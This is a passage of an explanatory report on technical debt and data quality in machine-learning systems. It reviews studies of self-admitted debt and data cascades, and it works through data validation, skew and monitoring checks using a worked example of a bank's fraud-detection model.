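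Higher pay does not always improve data quality. Some field workers made up data when they had no incentive, and others did so when they were paid per task. Large payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind. One health project had more success with immediate feedback, which made its collectors more aware of data quality.

Sambasivan and colleagues want employers to count data collection, documentation and repair towards promotion, and want conferences to treat research on data as mainstream. They also suggest sharing credit with the experts and field workers who supply the data. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, Sambasivan's (2021) summary for Google's research blog, also calls for standard measures of how faithfully data represent the world. Without such measures, managers have little basis for rewarding someone who improves a dataset.

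The incentive explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare teams that rewarded data work with teams that did not. All the interviewees were AI practitioners, so their accounts of the motives of nurses, doctors and patrollers are second-hand.

### Debt that programmers admit in comments

Interviews depend on memory, but programmers also record shortcuts as they take them, in code comments such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt and use a trained classifier to find it in large collections of code.

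*An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 others and found that comments in which developers admit to technical debt were about twice as common in the machine-learning projects. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the comparison and added projects built around large language models. The table shows its results for 159 projects of each kind.

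| Kind of project | Comments that admit debt | Median days until the first one | Median days one lasts | Share later removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 3.95% | 492 | 553 | 49.1% |
| Other machine learning | 4.10% | 204 | 401 | 53.9% |
| No machine learning | 3.23% | 1,005 | 776 | 55.8% |

Machine-learning projects still had more admitted debt than ordinary ones, but 1.27 times as much instead of twice as much. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that better tools have narrowed the gap. The choice of projects may also explain the change, since they took their machine-learning projects from the earlier study but describe a new search for the ordinary ones.

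Even the smaller gap is uncertain, because the classifier makes many mistakes. The researchers read 377 of the comments it had flagged in language-model projects and found that in 44% of them, developers had not admitted any debt. They did not report the same check for the other two groups. If 44% of the flagged comments in machine-learning projects were also false alarms, but only 29% of those in ordinary projects were, the true rate would be 2.3% in both.

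The timing results also need caution. The researchers report that files in language-model projects went a median of 1,144 days before the first admission of debt. But they describe these projects as developed since November 2022, and they finished collecting data in early November 2025, less than 1,100 days later. For machine-learning projects, the median rose from 10 days in the earlier study to 441 in the new one, which Selvanayagam and colleagues attribute to the projects' growing maturity. But the dates of old comments don't change as a project ages, so a difference in which files the two studies counted may explain at least part of the increase.

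More fundamentally, programmers can admit only the debt they know about. Someone who uses an upstream score will not write a comment about the risk if they do not know that the score's owners are about to correct it. Searching comments therefore misses much of what Sculley and colleagues called hidden debt. Programmers may also choose not to mention debt they know about. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Never Work in Theory, 2023) discusses a study that found admitted debt to be broadly similar in companies and open-source projects. However, the study raised the possibility that developers hold back when an admission might affect their careers.

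### Debt from data preparation

The studies differ on which parts of a project are most prone to debt. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bhatia and colleagues found the most debt-prone parts to be data preprocessing and the code that generates models. In the language-model projects, by contrast, Selvanayagam and colleagues traced 30% of admitted debt to deployment and monitoring, 23% to pretraining and only 10% to data preparation. Many teams that use language models rely on a model that someone else trained, so they may prepare less data.

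Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, listed 34 possible causes of debt in code. They based the list on the ways a team might skip a common task, such as handling missing values, do too little of it or do it incorrectly. In two online sessions of about two hours, nine practitioners in Brazil then rated whether each cause occurs in practice and how relevant it is.

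The practitioners kept 30 of the causes and rated 24 as highly relevant. Of these 24, 14 concerned data preprocessing, which the researchers call the most critical phase. However, 17 of the original 34 causes concerned preprocessing. The practitioners rated 82% of those as highly relevant, compared with 59% of the rest. Preprocessing therefore still leads, but by less than the raw count suggests.

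One participant described comparing two models without noticing that each had used a different version of a dataset. The results were very poor, but the cause wasn't obvious because the program ran normally. Another said that doing a step wrongly is worse than leaving it out. This seems to be partly because an omission is easier to notice.

The study included only nine people, all known to the researchers, so it can't show how often these problems occur elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that the discussion sometimes drifted from the cost of maintaining code to the accuracy of models. They left deployment and monitoring off the list because they thought those phases do not typically produce machine-learning code, so the study could not find the debt that Selvanayagam and colleagues found there.

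### Old and new debts in language models and agents

Two papers from 2026 trace the old categories of debt into newer systems. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of debt. They linked these to six safety hazards and 12 security weaknesses, and collected 34 guidelines for reducing them. In one of their examples, a team leaves a software package installed after it stops using it, and a flaw in the package can still let an attacker in.

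Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, then worked out what each of the 31 types would look like in a system of agents. The table lists five of these types and the number of reviewed studies that discuss each.

| Type of debt | Studies (of 60) | Form in a system of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or unstable data | 27 | Wrong or incomplete memory that several agents share |
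| Glue code | 18 | Fragile code that coordinates the agents |
| Configuration | 12 | Badly chosen settings for prompts, memory or tools |
| Hidden feedback loops | 9 | Agents that reinforce one another's behaviour |
| Undeclared consumers | 6 | Agents that rely on one another's outputs without any record of it |

Data debt ranks first, but the ranking is based on counts of papers rather than systems. The 2015 debt paper is one of the 60 papers counted, and many of the others build on it, so the ranking partly reflects how often researchers repeat its list. The transfer to agents is also theoretical, because Tukur and colleagues measured no working agents. They decided in advance that each of the 31 types would have exactly one counterpart in agent systems, so their method could not have shown that a type no longer mattered.

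The comments that Selvanayagam and colleagues collected give more direct evidence of what is new. After removing false alarms and comments too vague to classify, they had 143 from language-model projects, and 22% of these did not fit the existing categories. In half of that group (11% of the 143), programmers postponed a change until the owners of outside software updated it. In another 6%, they worked around missing features or faults in models and the software that runs them. One noted that Claude 3 had no official tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads. In the remaining 5%, programmers put off making code run faster on specialised hardware.

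Dependence on a model provider resembles the unstable data dependencies described in 2015, except that the programmer can no longer go to the team that owns the source and ask it to delay a change. A newer problem is that a small change in a prompt's wording can break a sequence of steps that depends on the model's reply. Selvanayagam and colleagues cite an earlier study that found prompt design to be a main source of debt in programs that use language models. For agents, Tukur and colleagues add what they call sustainability debt, the energy and money that a badly designed system wastes through repeated calls to a model.

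### Cost, and whether repairs prevent failures

If data debt matters as much as these studies suggest, teams that reduce it should have fewer failures or spend less time on maintenance. The Microsoft survey, the cascade interviews, the comment searches and the focus groups did not test this.

Amershi and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how far their team had clear goals for a stage of the work, carried it out consistently, documented it, automated it, measured it and kept improving it. The average of the six ratings rose with respondents' ratings of their team's effectiveness at that stage (rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.76). But the same person gave both ratings, so someone with a high opinion of the team would tend to score it highly on both. The researchers acknowledge that they had no objective measure to compare the ratings with.

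Selvanayagam and colleagues cite research on ordinary software that links debt admitted in code comments to more maintenance work and more frequent changes. This doesn't show that the debt caused the extra work, because people also have more occasions to leave a comment in code they change often.

In a direct test of repairing a data fault, Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label in a health program and removed most of its racial disparity. This is strong evidence for fixing one serious fault, but the study covered a single program with a badly chosen label and did not test the gradual build-up of dependencies.

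A company with many models could run a similar test on dependencies by removing unneeded inputs from a random half of its models and counting the failures in both halves. In the earlier example, removing ten of a model's 20 inputs lowered its yearly chance of a harmful change from 64% to 40%. The test would need about 70 models in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Google had enough models for this, since its index for predicting advert clicks covered hundreds of them.

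## Checks on data before and after deployment

Automatic checks can catch many data faults before or soon after they reach a model, but each check misses some. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments a day. A model estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent, and the bank blocks the riskiest. Every night, the bank adds the day's payments to the training data for the next version of the model. A fault in Monday's data can therefore affect both Monday's decisions and later versions of the model.

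### Checking a batch against a schema

The first check compares the batch with a schema, a list of what each column should contain.

| Column | Type | Allowed values | Must be present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in cents | Whole number | 1 to 5,000,000 | Every payment |
| Currency | Text | EUR, GBP, USD | Every payment |
| Age of card in days | Whole number | 0 to 3,650 | At least 99% of payments |

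Baylor, Breck and colleagues (2017), in *TFX*, describe how Google's platform for training and running models carries out such checks:

1. The platform calculates statistics for each column, such as the share of missing values, the range and the most common entries.
2. It drafts a schema from a sample of the data. The team corrects the draft and keeps it up to date.
3. It compares each new batch with the schema and gives a short description of every mismatch.
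4. It suggests a change to the schema that would make the new data acceptable. An engineer decides whether to accept the change or repair the data.

Suppose Monday's batch contains 300 payments in Polish złoty and is missing the card age for 3% of payments. The bank has just started serving customers in Poland, so the engineer adds the new currency to the schema. A fault in another team's program caused the missing ages, so the engineer excludes card age from training until that team fixes the program.

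If the first draft of a schema is based on a faulty sample, the schema will record the fault as normal. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) suggests that engineers write down what they expect before they look at the data, so that the data don't influence their expectations.

A schema also misses any wrong value that falls within the allowed range. If a supplier of card terminals starts sending amounts in whole euros instead of cents, a payment of €45 arrives as 45 instead of 4,500, and the schema allows both. In *Data Smells in Public Datasets*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2021) looked for recurring problems in 25 popular datasets. Eleven had missing values and five stored numbers as text, which a schema can reveal. Nine had columns with no stated unit, and a schema can't fill in the missing unit. These were fairly small public tables, and one researcher inspected them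 by hand, so the counts are weak evidence about data inside companies.

### Comparing distributions

The error in the amounts becomes visible when the bank compares Monday's batch with earlier ones. The system in Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, measures the distance between two batches by the largest difference in any value's frequency:

d(p, q) = max over values v of |p(v) − q(v)|

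Here p(v) is the share of records with the value v in the old data, and q(v) is the share in the new batch. For a numerical column such as the amount, engineers can first group the values into ranges. Suppose that the supplier that switched to euros handles 10% of payments and that its payments have the usual mix of amounts.

| Recorded amount | Usual share | Monday's share | Difference (percentage points) |
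|---|---|---|---|
| Under €10 | 30.0% | 36.8% | +6.8 |
| €10 to €100 | 50.0% | 45.2% | −4.8 |
| €100 to €1,000 | 18.0% | 16.2% | −1.8 |
| Over €1,000 | 2.0% | 1.8% | −0.2 |

The distance is 0.068. If the bank has set a threshold of 0.05, the alarm goes off, and the engineer can see which range has grown. If the supplier handled only 5% of payments, the distance would be 0.034, too small to set off the alarm. A threshold of 0.03 would catch this smaller fault, but it would also cause more alarms on public holidays and other unusual days.

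An ordinary significance test is a poor substitute for a threshold because it flags tiny changes in large batches. With 100,000 payments a day, a rise from 30% to 30.5% in the share under €10 is about 2.4 standard errors. That is statistically significant and may well be a real change, but it probably does the model no harm.

The distance is also easy to understand. Baylor and colleagues want it to be clear from every alarm what the engineer should fix. They give the KL divergence, a more abstract measure of the difference between distributions, as an example of a measure that does not make this clear.

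This distance can miss changes in rare values. If payments in pounds make up 1% of the batch and all of them go missing, the distance is only 0.01. A separate rule in the schema, such as a minimum number of payments in pounds, would catch this. Comparing inputs also can't detect a distribution shift that changes only how the inputs relate to fraud.

Images and sound recordings have no columns of this kind. Breck and colleagues found that teams working only with such data thought many data checks did not apply to them. The researchers recommend that these teams look at the raw data themselves, partly because this can expose backgrounds that tend to appear with a particular label.

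### False alarms

A bank that checks many columns every day will get false alarms even if each check is reliable. If it checks 200 columns, and each has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on any day, it will get one false alarm a day on average. If a real fault occurs once a month, only about one alarm in 31 is genuine.

Baylor and colleagues report that engineers tend to switch off checks that often raise false alarms or are hard to understand. A very low alarm threshold can therefore protect a system less than a moderate one, because the team may stop reading the alarms.

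Better methods can raise precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested a new method at a large technology company and found that its precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. With the same improvement at the bank, about 14 of every 15 alarms would still be false, and the gain could be quite different at another company.

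### Training-serving skew

A batch can pass both checks and still cause model errors if the live system computes the same inputs differently than the training code does, a problem called training-serving skew. It often arises because engineers want flexible code for experiments but fast code for live use, so they write two programs for the same calculation. It can also arise when a team adds an input that has no history, because the live system measures the input directly while the team has to reconstruct past values from other records.

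A model ranks the apps that visitors see in Google's Play store. Engineers compared its training data with the logs of its live inputs from the same day and found that a few inputs were always present in the training data but always missing from the logs. Baylor and colleagues report that removing this difference raised the rate of app installs on the store's main page by 2%.

The 2% comes from an experiment on live visitors, so it is good evidence of the fault's effect. However, it is a single case, chosen by the platform's own developers, and their paper gives no margin of error. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault, because test data prepared like the training data would also have contained the inputs that were missing from the live data.

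Comparing statistics worked at Google because the inputs were missing every time. Skew that affects few examples is harder to find. Suppose the bank's model uses the number of payments made with a card in the past hour. The nightly training program counts these from complete records, but the live program uses a copy that is ten minutes behind. If a thief makes six payments in five minutes, the sixth has a count of five in the training data and zero in live use. The schema allows both numbers, and such bursts are too rare to change the distribution much.

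Breck and colleagues recommend saving a sample of live inputs, each with an identifier, and looking up the same examples in the training data. The values should match exactly, so the comparison needs no threshold. It won't reveal a bug that affects the training and live inputs alike, which is one reason they also recommend testing the code that computes the inputs. One Google team discovered during an interview with them that a thousand-line file of such code had no tests.

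TFX prevents one form of skew by saving the data transformation steps with the trained model, so that the same steps run in training and in live use. This would not remove the ten-minute delay at the bank, because the two programs would still apply those steps to different records.

### Testing a new version before release

After training a new version of the model on Monday's batch, the bank can compare the new version's AUC with a fixed minimum and with the current version's AUC. It needs both comparisons. If the bank only required each version's AUC to be no more than 0.005 below the last, the AUC could fall by a total of 0.05 over ten versions without any of them failing. If it checked only the minimum, it would accept a version that was much worse than the last but still met the minimum.

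Neither comparison protects against leakage, such as Baylor and colleagues' example of training data that accidentally include the label. Leakage detectors are more likely to find this.

The bank can also start by giving the new version a small share of live payments, a practice called canarying. This reveals crashes and wildly wrong outputs. But if 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a version that handles 1% of payments would get only about two frauds a day, too few to show whether it detects fraud better or worse than the old one. Many of the Google teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed used canarying, mostly because their release software made it easy. One team without such software had tried it once and found it so painful that it never wanted to do it again.

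Teams do not always welcome checks on new model versions. When Google first built the component that tests models before release, no product team had asked for it, and few switched it on. Using it took extra work and computing power, and a failed check could leave a team running an old model. Teams became eager to use it after a failure in production that it would have prevented. Baylor and colleagues therefore planned to switch it on by default.

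They also observe that most of the bugs they saw changed a model's scores dramatically, so loose thresholds were enough to catch them. They acknowledge that they may have missed subtler bugs.

### Predicted and observed rates

After release, the bank can compare the model's average prediction with what actually happened:

prediction bias = average predicted probability − observed rate

If a model gives Monday's 100,000 payments an average fraud risk of 0.2%, the bank should find about 200 frauds among them. If it finds 400, criminals may have adopted a new method, or an input to the model may have broken. Sculley and colleagues call comparing predictions with outcomes in this way a surprisingly useful diagnostic, but they point out that a model can pass the check by always predicting the average. Such a model would give every payment a risk of 0.2%, so it couldn't tell fraudulent payments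 from honest ones.

Separate results for each country expose that particular model:

| Country | Payments | Actual frauds | Frauds predicted at 0.2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 90 | 180 |
| B | 10,000 | 110 | 20 |
| Both | 100,000 | 200 | 200 |

A model that gave each payment the average risk for its country would also pass this test, so the bank also needs a measure of ranking, such as AUC.

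Breck and colleagues describe a Google team with a worldwide service that had no way to notice poor predictions in a single country. But results for small groups are noisy. A country with 20 expected frauds a day will usually have between 11 and 29 by chance, so a bank has to accept wide limits there or combine several days of results.

### Late labels

An advertiser learns within moments whether someone clicked, but fraud labels take much longer because they depend on customers noticing payments they did not make. Suppose a bank waits 30 days for customers' reports before it counts a day's frauds. If a fault lets through 100 extra frauds a day, about 3,000 will have gone through before the bank can check the first affected day's predictions against those reports.

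Early reports can shorten the delay. If customers report 10% of frauds within two days, the bank normally receives 20 early reports for each day's payments and will now receive 30. The difference on one day could be chance, but 210 reports over a week instead of 140 would be nearly six standard deviations above the usual number. This works only if customers notice the extra frauds as quickly as the usual ones.

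Breck and colleagues also suggest paying people to label a sample of live inputs. This is expensive for rare events, because a random sample of 1,000 payments would contain about two frauds. The bank will also never get customer reports about payments it blocked, just as a lender never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Limits on actions and upstream alerts

Some checks need no labels, such as the limit Sculley and colleagues recommend on how often a system may take an action, set high enough that normal use doesn't reach it. If the bank usually blocks 300 payments a day, it might set a limit of 1,000. A fault that made every payment look fraudulent would then inconvenience 1,000 customers instead of 100,000 before the blocking stopped and someone investigated. The bank also needs a lower limit, because the upper one wouldn't catch a model that stops blocking payments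 altogether.

Other faults are easiest to detect at their source. Suppose the service that supplies exchange rates fails and keeps sending Friday's rates on Monday. The rates are in range and look much like the correct ones, so checking the schema or comparing distributions won't reveal the problem, but the service's engineers may already know about it. Sculley and colleagues want such sources to send alerts directly to the systems that depend on them, and recommend automatic responses when waiting for a person would take too long. The bank could, for example, switch to a model that doesn't use exchange rates.

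Breck and colleagues report that several Google teams had assumed they could leave this work to others. Some expected the larger service that supplied their data to catch any problems, and others expected the engineers of the larger system that used their predictions to do so. But the supplier may not need the data to be as accurate as the smaller team does, and a small model's errors can be hidden by a large system's ordinary variation. Alerts also can't reach an undeclared consumer.

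### The ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues combined checks like these into a list of 28 tests, with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and sharing the results, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals.

The bank might score as follows:

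| Group | Automatic tests | Tests by hand | Points (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Model development | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The bank's final score is 1.5. Breck and colleagues interpret a score above 1 and up to 2 as a first attempt at making a system fit for live use, a score above 2 and up to 3 as "reasonably tested", and a score above 5 as exceptional. Adding an automatic check for training-serving skew would raise both the bank's monitoring total and its final score to 2.5. A second new monitoring test would not raise the final score, because model development would still have 2.5 points.

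Taking the minimum of the group scores prevents a team from making up for poor monitoring with excellent data tests, but it also means that much useful work does not raise the final score. Breck and colleagues acknowledge this, although they also write that adding any test will raise the score, which is true only of the group's total. Every test within a group has equal weight, so a check for skew counts no more than being able to add new inputs quickly, even though the researchers call the skew check perhaps the most important of all.

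Researchers who interviewed 36 Google teams found that more than half of the tests they asked about were in at least partial use at half or more of the teams, but no test was in use at more than 80% of them. The check for training-serving skew was among the least common, although such skew had caused problems in production for many teams. The researchers thought this was partly because the check is difficult to implement. They calculated that a hypothetical team using TFX with its standard recommendations would already count as reasonably tested, but they had not yet measured any real teams using it.

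The interviews are good evidence that a checklist helps teams notice gaps, since several decided to add tests as a result. The interviews don't show that the score predicts failures, because Breck and colleagues adjusted how they interpreted the score to fit their impressions of Google's own systems and did not compare how often high-scoring and low-scoring systems failed.

### Records of where data came from

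Suppose the bank discovers on Thursday that some of Monday's amounts were in euros. It then needs to find out which models trained on Monday's batch. Statistics can't show this, but lineage records can. Versioning preserves the dataset as it stood at each training run, so engineers can repeat the run with corrected amounts and compare the results. A datasheet can also help, because it documents why and how people collected the dataset, who labelled it and which uses it suits.

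Breck and colleagues recommend testing that when a user asks a company to delete personal data, the deletion also reaches the training data and any models trained on them. A company can do this only if it has recorded where the data went. Some records also make automatic checks possible. For example, if a team keeps a list of withdrawn or prohibited inputs, a program can reject any model that uses one.

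The evidence on whether people keep such records is indirect. Gaps seem to be common, since the UCR archive has incomplete records, the data cascade interviews revealed poor documentation, and Shome and colleagues found missing units. But public datasets may have worse records than a company's own data, and none of these studies counted how many teams maintain datasheets or lineage records.

### The EU AI Act and technical standards

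Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will make some data checks a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. Among other things, providers will have to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems (Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of products under EU safety law (Annex I). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply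 by 2 August 2030 regardless.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard (one the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. A separate international series, ISO/IEC 5259, covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, but following it does not bring the same legal presumption.

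The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to check results by group. A developer can't compare a model's errors across ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which, and EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The new Article 4a lets providers and users of AI systems process these data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and it specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must strictly control access. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. This protects privacy, but a team that later wants to check whether the bias has returned may have to collect the data again.
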